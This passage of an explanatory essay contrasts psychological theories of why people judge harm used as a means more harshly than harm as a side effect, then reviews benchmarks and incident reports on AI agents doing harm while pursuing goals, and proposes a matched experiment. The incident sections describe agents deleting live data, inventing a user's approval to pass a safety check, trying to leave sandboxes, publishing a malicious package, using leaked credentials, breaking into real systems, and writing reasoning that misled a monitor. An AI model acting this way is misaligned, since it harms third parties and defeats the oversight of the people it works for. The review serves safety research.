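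In the push case, the fast mechanism sets off an alarm about harming the man, while the slower process favours saving five people, so the two conflict. In the switch case, the man's death is on a side branch of the plan, so the fast mechanism sets off no alarm, and the slower process still favours saving the five. When people judge somebody else, they may imagine performing the action themselves, which would set off the same alarm.

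Greene calls this the modular myopia hypothesis. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* (2014) explains why the mechanism would check only the main chain. Every action has a huge number of further effects, and following them all would take too much effort. Greene suggests that the mechanism evolved to stop people from planning violence that would provoke retaliation and make them lose the benefits of cooperation.

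If the mechanism mainly monitors a person's own actions, people should react more strongly to performing violence than to watching it, even when the violence is fake. In experiments by Cushman, Wendy Mendes and colleagues, participants hit a false leg with a hammer or smashed a doll's head against a table. They had a strong negative reaction to doing this themselves, but not to watching someone else do it. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that Greene may have chosen results that fit a story he already had.

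In the clinic example, the mechanism would detect clinic B's crash on the main chain of M but miss clinic A's outage in S. The alarm might be weak, because crashing a computer system takes no muscle force. The slower process would score both plans the same.

However, the mechanism does not exactly match the line between means and side effects. When the trolley loops back towards the five, the man's body has to stop it, so the collision is a means. Yet people mostly approve of diverting the trolley. Greene replies that turning the trolley away from the five makes sense on its own, and that the collision belongs to a secondary causal chain. But the plan still fails without the collision. If Greene is right about what the mechanism checks, the mechanism misses some harms that the plan relies on.

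Another of the 2009 experiments has the opposite problem. Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save five people, and a workman is standing in his way. People gave an average rating of 6.25 if Joe ran into the workman and knocked him off, but only 4.98 if Joe deliberately pushed him off to get past. Greene and his colleagues count the second case as harm used as a means, although Joe needs the workman out of the way, not hurt. They acknowledge this difficulty, a version of the closeness problem. The reanalysis of 19 dilemmas is better evidence because it does not depend on a single story.

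Greene calls the theory an approximation. It does not explain why people object more to dropping a man through a trapdoor than to using his body on the looping track, since both use him as a means without personal force.

### Learned values for subgoals

Cushman develops the planning idea differently, by asking how people come up with subgoals. Past experience narrows the choice, since it would take far too long to consider every possible subgoal and check whether it would help. When someone wants a sandwich, getting bread comes to mind quickly because it has worked before.

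This is model-free learning, which attaches a value to the action itself. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after it has eaten so much that it ignores the food, because pressing still has the value it learned earlier. At other times the rat stops, as if it had worked out that pressing would only bring more food. Animals and people seem able to choose in both ways.

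Cushman suggests that people learn the value of subgoals the way the rat learns the value of the lever. Harming someone has usually led to distress, retaliation or punishment, so the subgoal "harm a person" acquires a strongly negative value. When a plan requires that subgoal, the person feels resistance to it, even if the harm would save five lives. Harm that is only a side effect is not a subgoal, so it does not trigger this resistance. Only the slower system, which predicts the plan's outcomes, can take it into account.

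Someone working out plan M would hesitate when she reached "crash clinic B", because similar subgoals had gone badly before. She could work out plan S without considering any harmful subgoal. She would avoid S only if she also predicted clinic A's outage and gave it enough weight.

This account has an advantage over Greene's, because people can learn to dislike harmful subgoals that involve no physical force. If the resistance comes from how people choose subgoals, they should also feel it about any unpleasant subgoal, even when nobody else is involved. In Cushman's example, people should be more reluctant to smear animal faeces on themselves to keep a hungry wolf away than to put up with the same mess as a side effect of escaping. Neither an account based on how people judge other people's intentions nor a moral rule against harm predicts this.

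Cushman reported that preliminary results supported the prediction, but they were unpublished, and he said more research was needed. They are therefore weak evidence for a claim that could decide between the theories. A good test would keep the amount of unpleasantness and the person's control over it the same, and change only whether the plan relied on the unpleasantness.

### Why only subgoals?

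Cushman's account explains why a harmful subgoal would feel bad, but it also has to explain why a foreseen side effect would not. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that Cushman should compare harming someone as a goal with doing something that one knows will harm someone. Cushman instead compares harming a person with diverting a train. Harming a person has led to worse results in the past, but someone who diverts the train in the switch case also knows that doing so will kill a man.

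Harmful goals and harmful side effects have both gone badly for people in the past. A child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a shelf, knowing that the other toys will fall and break, gets told off even though breaking them was not her goal. The doctrine of double effect would excuse a foreseen harm only if it was unavoidable and the benefit was large enough, and few everyday harms meet those conditions. Experience therefore probably does not teach people to fear harmful goals more than harmful side effects.

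Cushman could answer that this kind of learning applies only to goals. Ayars finds little evidence for that, and points out it would be an odd way to learn. Someone who has learned not to touch fire should also hesitate to reach into a fire for food she dropped, even though touching the fire is not her goal.

In experiments that Cushman and Adam Morris published in 2015, participants chose numbers that usually led to particular colours, and then to rewards. They learned to value reaching a colour, not just choosing a number. But they both foresaw the colour and aimed at it. To support Cushman's account, an experiment would have to include a result that participants foresaw but did not aim at, and show that they did not attach a value to producing it.

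Ayars also argues that disliking an action is not enough to make someone think it is wrong. A man who has lived through a café robbery may dread going to cafés, but he does not condemn other people for going. Learned aversion might still contribute to a moral judgment, but something else has to lead a person from not wanting to do something to believing that nobody should do it.

Limited planning alone therefore does not produce the line between means and side effects, in people or in programs. Something also has to evaluate the planner's subgoals and ignore its side effects, or give them less weight.

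### What people leave out when they plan

Research on planning confirms that people search narrowly. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues review experiments in which people choose a series of moves to collect rewards. In one task, the best route required accepting a large loss early to get bigger gains later. Participants thought ahead along several routes, but stopped considering those that looked unpromising.

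This habit could make people avoid harm, but it would not by itself distinguish means from side effects. Clinic A's outage comes at the first step of S, and clinic B's crash comes at the first step of M. Someone who gave up on a route as soon as it brought a serious loss would abandon both plans.

People also simplify the problem before they solve it. According to one theory in the review, they build a mental model with just enough detail to find a good plan. Like a planner with a sparse world model, a person could then find S without considering clinic A.

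But this does not explain the trolley ratings, because the stories state every death explicitly. A reader of the switch case knows that the man on the side track will die. Greene and Cushman therefore have to say that one part of the mind disregards a harm the person is fully aware of, which is a stronger claim than that people overlook side effects.

People do search more widely when they have more time and skill. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies of a game in which players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. A computer model of human play searches only some of the possible moves and randomly leaves out features of the board to imitate lapses of attention. When researchers fit the model to real players, they find that experts plan further ahead and miss fewer features than beginners. Other work links time pressure to shallower planning.

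These studies used games and simple reward tasks, so they do not measure whether people treat harmful means and side effects differently. But they suggest that the difference might shrink with skill. An experienced engineer who notices that plan S will cut off clinic A may come to dislike S as much as M, without growing more comfortable with crashing clinic B.

On Greene's theory, the gap could also shrink when people have more time to think, because they could give more weight to the slower process, which treats M and S alike. Researchers have hurried or distracted people judging moral dilemmas, with mixed results. But those experiments mostly measure how willing people are to sacrifice one person for several, which could rise or fall equally for means and side effects without changing the gap between them.

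Irrelevant factors can influence these judgments even in people trained in ethics. Cushman describes a study he ran with Eric Schwitzgebel on about 300 philosophers and 900 other academics. The order in which people read the trolley cases affected their ratings, at least as strongly for philosophers as for the others. It also affected whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect as a general principle.

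### Whether the origin of the line counts against it

Cushman concludes that the line looks like "a psychological mistake", because the best explanations trace it to mental processes that do not exist for moral purposes. Greene likewise suspects that it reflects the limits of the mind rather than a deep moral truth. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the argument that we should not trust some of our moral beliefs, because they come from a process that checks only part of a plan, and such a process is not a reliable guide to what is right.

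The second step needs more support than the psychology provides. A mechanism that ignores side effects does miss something important, which is the harm to people like the patients of clinic A. We could correct the mistake by becoming as alarmed by S as we are by M, or by becoming as calm about M as we are about S, and the experiments don't show which correction to make. Cushman himself accepts that an accident of psychology could happen to match a moral truth, or encourage people to behave in ways that make everyone better off.

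He gives a separate reason to doubt that the line matters. Someone who foresees a harm without wanting it seems just as likely to do harm again, whether he caused it as a means or as a side effect. That is plausible if the plan works the first time. But if the harm fails to occur, only an agent that was relying on it has a reason to try again to cause it. People who live with such agents could reasonably care about that difference, even if their sense of it began as a shortcut in planning.

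## Tests and incidents: do AI agents consider harms while pursuing a goal?

We have to infer from an AI agent's actions, and from any reasoning it writes down, whether it predicted a harm, gave it any weight or relied on it to reach the goal. An agent built on a language model has no harm weight or list of subgoals that we can look up. Most tests so far address only part of this. They give the agent an ordinary task with an obvious but damaging way to finish it, and count how often the agent takes that way.

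### Desktop tasks with hidden harms

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models as *computer-use agents*, which operate a desktop computer through its mouse and keyboard. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in three groups of 30. In the first group, the instruction looks harmless but the context makes it harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to copy a file's text into a comment on someone's post, and the text is a death threat. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted every file. The third group has contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by letting everybody read and change them.

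Another language model judged each run by reading the agent's reasoning and actions. It decided whether the agent intended to do the undesired thing, which counted as pursuing the goal blindly, and whether the agent fully carried it out. The judge agreed with human labels 93.75 percent of the time on a sample of 48 runs. All 48 came from one agent, GPT-4.1, so we know less about the judge's accuracy on the other eight agents.

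On average, the agents showed blind pursuit in 80.8 percent of tasks and carried out the undesired act in 41.3 percent. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Blind pursuit | Undesired act carried out | Share of blind pursuit carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
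| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, did the least damage of the four models because it was bad at using a computer. It planned worse actions than GPT-5 did, but usually failed to carry them out. A test that measured only damage would have ranked it safest.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it acts, yet it had the highest rate of blind pursuit of the nine models, so longer reasoning is not enough to make an agent consider harm. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning increases blind pursuit, because the models differ in many other ways and DeepSeek-R1 also worked without seeing the screen.

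Shayegani and colleagues read individual runs and found recurring patterns, though they did not count them. In *execution-first bias*, the agent works out how to take the next step without considering whether to take it. GPT-4.1 opened the file containing the death threat, repeated the threat in its notes, then planned where to click to copy it. The agent resembled a forward planner that includes clinic A's outage in every later state but checks only whether the service is running.

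In a *thought-action disconnect*, the agent recognizes a problem and then acts as if it hadn't. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the requested setting anyway. More accurate prediction would not have helped, because the model had already identified the problem correctly. In a related pattern, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but continued because the user had asked for it.

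Adding instructions to the prompt reduced blind pursuit. One prompt included an instruction to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and ethics, and another added an instruction to pause and reflect before each step. Blind pursuit fell from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1. With the reflective prompt, it fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4, though one small model got slightly worse. We can't attribute these improvements to extra thought alone, because the prompts also specified what the agent should care about. In the clinic example, such a prompt could help the agent predict clinic A's outage, lead it to give that harm more weight, or both.

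BLIND-ACT measures whether agents consider harm at all, and few of its tasks bear on the difference between means and side effects. When an agent posts the death threat, for example, it is doing what the user asked, so the harm is neither a means nor a side effect. The user's request did not reveal that the text was a threat.

### Newer coding agents

Developers have since released much stronger models, and these still do damage on ordinary tasks. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 150 tasks that involve writing shell scripts, short programs that give commands to a computer's operating system. To make each task, a language model slightly changed the wording of an existing one and wrote a test for one particular harm. The researchers kept a task only if an earlier agent had completed it and caused that harm, then selected the 150 that two judge models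 had rated most highly.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The agents completed nearly every task, so a user who checked only the requested result would usually have found nothing wrong.

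In Chen and colleagues' main example, the harm is a means, although they describe these harms as side effects. The user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and numbers the lines, without adding the same contents again if the user reruns it. The agent's script empties the source file after copying it, under a comment about avoiding a repeat. If we remove that effect from the plan, a second run adds the contents again and the script fails the user's requirement. The agent could instead have had the script record elsewhere that the files were already merged.

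A benchmark that counts emptied files includes both harm done as a means and harm done as a side effect, but its total cannot show whether agents avoid one kind more than the other. The harm tests examine only the final state of the computer, so they don't show whether the agent foresaw the damage, and they miss any damage it repaired before finishing.

Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier agents had already done harm, so the 58.2 percent figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. People who reviewed 25 of these tasks judged 84 percent of them valid, so a few of the counted harms may be things a user would have expected. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a much lower rate on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, even though these tasks also contain traps. Eleven models took an unauthorized action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting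 the wrong person, in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4 percent for the other kinds of trap. Many of these failures may therefore be bad guesses about what the user wanted, which an agent can make even if it cares about harm.

Stating an agent's limits in the request can also hide the problem. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared versions of the same tasks with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never went beyond its task when given the statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of cases without it, for example by deleting unrelated files. The agent could search equally well in both versions, but only one gave it an explicit rule. An agent that stays within stated limits may not work out those limits for itself.

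### Capability and training

Destructive actions have become less common in some newer models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a test of destructive actions in live computer systems. The failure rate was 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

Later models have not continued this trend smoothly. Anthropic built two simulations based on its 2026 cybersecurity incidents and ran eight models in them. One was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the agent has to break into a computer and find hidden data. The agent could succeed only by going outside the limits of the exercise. The other gave agents coding tasks they could not complete without testing or breaking out of a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

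| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, but it did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. If capability alone determined these rates, its rates should be close to those of Mythos 5 or further in the same direction.

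Anthropic suspects that much of the difference between models comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in training in a way its developers did not intend. In a third simulation, the agent could reach its goal only by attacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking carried it out in 38 percent of runs. The exploits were deliberately simple, so this training gave the model no obvious advantage in finding plans. It seems to have made the model more willing to use a harmful plan that the ordinary version rejected or never considered.

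These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wider search, because the models differ in training as well as in how far they can plan ahead. To isolate search, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with different limits on how long it could reason.

### What incident records reveal

Incidents outside tests can involve harms that nobody designed, but their records often omit what the agent predicted. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified reported failures of AI coding agents and found that 75.1 percent degraded a system, 31.1 percent involved data loss and 18.5 percent involved a security breach. Some incidents fell into more than one category. People rarely report tasks that went well, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail.

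In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. An explanation written afterward can't establish whether the agent predicted the loss or weighed it before deleting the data. Building Lemkin's app did not require deleting the data, so the loss was either a side effect or an accident.

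Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes another deletion in more detail. During internal use, the model was working on an experiment that needed computing power another job was using. A safety check required the user's explicit approval for destructive operations. The model passed the check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user approved the deletion.

The model foresaw the job's deletion, because it had mentioned it in advance. The deletion was also a means, since the experiment needed the computing power it would free. The false quotation was a means too, because the check would have blocked the deletion without it. Anthropic does not report whether anyone lost valuable work or whether the model considered that possibility. The company found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

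Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives more detailed evidence from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was already using, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually broke into an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

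In a similar incident, an internal research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down automatically, and attacked unrelated systems nearby. Anthropic replayed this run with new instructions that let the model end an impossible task without a penalty. When the replay started just after the model had discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In the clinic example, this would be like telling a bounded planner that it could choose plan N, doing nothing, if it couldn't get the service running.

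### A side effect that became a means

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found that a user in the exercise would regularly install a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it.

Fifteen outside computers installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Mythos 5's plan needed only the user in the exercise to install the package, so these installations were a side effect. But one of them became a means in the next plan, when a company's scanner leaked its login details and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

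This is a problem if someone checks the plan only once, before the agent starts. Under the effect-deletion test, the outside installations would count as a side effect of the first plan. To catch the break-in, someone would have to run the test again when the agent changed its plan.

Mythos 5 considered the harm before publishing the package. When PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups made it suspect that the site was real, it wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be an attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and carried on. It had predicted a possible harm but did not weigh it against its goal, because it persuaded itself that the harm would not happen.

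Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident involving Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

### Predictions that favour the plan

A planner can miss a harm, predict it without scoring it, or score it. The Mythos 5 incident adds another possibility, that the agent's commitment to a plan changes what it predicts. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 percent to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1 percent that way.

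Better prediction may not make an agent safer if the agent interprets evidence in favour of its plan. In the clinic example, an agent that gave weight to harm and had W available stopped choosing S once it learned about clinic A's outage. But an agent like Mythos 5 could learn that the switch supplies power to the clinic and then decide that the clinic was probably empty that day.

Anthropic also replayed the incident with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs.

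This doesn't prove that the model gave no weight to harm. An outcome ranker that gains 10 points for success and loses 12 if it harms real people will go ahead unless it estimates the chance of harm at more than 83 percent. Evidence that raises its estimate from 10 to 60 percent therefore won't change its choice. Mythos 5 did stop trying to publish the package by its original route after an unmistakable message that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

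A rule's effect on an agent can weaken as the agent proceeds with its plan. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user at a fictional company when it found a real company with almost the same name. It broke into the real company's system, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its written reasoning shows that it knew the users were real, but it almost never considered whether it had permission to access the system.

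In that incident, reading the records was a means, because the model was searching them for the name. Anthropic does not explain whether deleting the account was supposed to help, so we can't say with confidence whether that harm was a means or a side effect. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69 percent of replays. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (about 67 percent). A notice prohibiting access reduced it to about 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator to zero. The model acted as if permission mattered more than the harm to the people whose records it read.

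### Judging a harm and planning around it

Language models can distinguish means from side effects when asked to judge a story. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to people and to two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both the people and the models judged a harm less permissible when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. The models could have learned this pattern from the human writing they were trained on, without having anything like Greene's alarm or Cushman's learned aversion to harmful subgoals.

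These judgments don't show how a model will plan. A model given a dilemma is told about the harm and asked for an opinion, but an agent has to notice the harm unprompted while it works. Shayegani and colleagues point out that an agent would refuse to post a death threat that appeared in the instruction itself, but would post it if it had to copy the words from a file.

Anthropic found a similar gap in the internal research model. It interrupted the model and asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or reducing what it planned to do. Opus 4.7 at first claimed to have permission in 75 percent of its answers. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's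 live system, the model always acknowledged that it had overstepped.

An agent may even recognize that an action is wrong while performing it. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 safety report on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, a model's ratings of plans S and M could be misleading about which plan it would carry out.

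### How far to trust the evidence

Most of these tests put agents in situations likely to go wrong. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until they reliably produced blind pursuit, and the automated tester in Anthropic's simulations tried to get the models to misbehave. Such tests are good for finding failures and for comparing agents under the same conditions, but they don't measure how often an agent will do harm in ordinary work.

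In the simulations, the newer models did severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. We can't tell how many of them would have stopped in a real system. The original incidents show that an agent can give the same justification when the system is real.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how an agent reached its decision. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that nobody operating the system would read its answer, it admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers, up from 13 percent, so at least some of the answers it gave without that assurance were unreliable. Its reasoning could also mislead an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

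Evidence from actions avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the agent considered the harm. For example, an emptied file proves that the agent emptied it, and the effect-deletion test can establish whether the plan needed it empty, but neither can show whether the agent thought the user might want the contents.

### A test that would separate means from side effects

None of these tests gives an agent two versions of the same task that differ only in whether the plan relies on the harm. Psychologists did this for people with the boat stories. Comparing plans S and M would be less controlled, because the plans harm different clinics through different actions.

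A matched test could use the same clinic and command in two versions. In both, the agent can disconnect a rack of computers, which takes the clinic's system down for a day and allows the agent's service to start. In the means version, the outage triggers a failover that frees a server for the service. In the side-effect version, disconnecting the rack frees electrical power for the agent's own machine. The harm, the number of steps and the agent's permissions are also the same, and only a few lines of the technical manual differ.

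Researchers could check the pair by running the command while protecting the clinic from the outage. The service should then fail to start in the means version but start normally in the side-effect version. Both versions should also include a slower plan that harms nobody and a way to stop without a penalty, so that an agent that cared about the clinic would have a good way to show it.

The side-effect version should come in two forms. In one, the manual states the outage as plainly as it does in the means version. In the other, the agent can learn about the outage only by looking up the rack in a list of equipment. The table shows how much harm to expect from three simple kinds of agent.

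| Agent | Means | Side effect, stated | Side effect, left for the agent to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | high | high | high |
| Gives equal weight to every harm it notices | low | low | high |
| Has only a rule against harmful means | low | high | high |

The middle column distinguishes an agent that overlooks side effects from one that has a rule against harmful means, which the first and last columns alone could not do. Researchers could then give the same agent more time to reason. If it had been overlooking the outage, it should check the equipment list more often and so do less harm in the last column. If it has only the rule, it should keep disconnecting the rack in both side-effect versions, however much time it has.

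The test also needs to show that the agent understood what its plan relied on. In some runs, the first command could leave the clinic's system unharmed. An agent in the means version would then have a reason to try again, but an agent in the side-effect version would not, because its service would already be running. Researchers could also have other copies of the model rate how acceptable the finished plans are, then compare those ratings with the model's actions.

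Such a study would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 50 and 60 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a difference between 15 and 20 percent would take about 900 runs of each. Running one clinic scenario that many times would mostly measure how agents respond to that scenario, so it would be better to divide the runs among many matched pairs with different kinds of harm, such as deleted files, leaked records and cancelled appointments.
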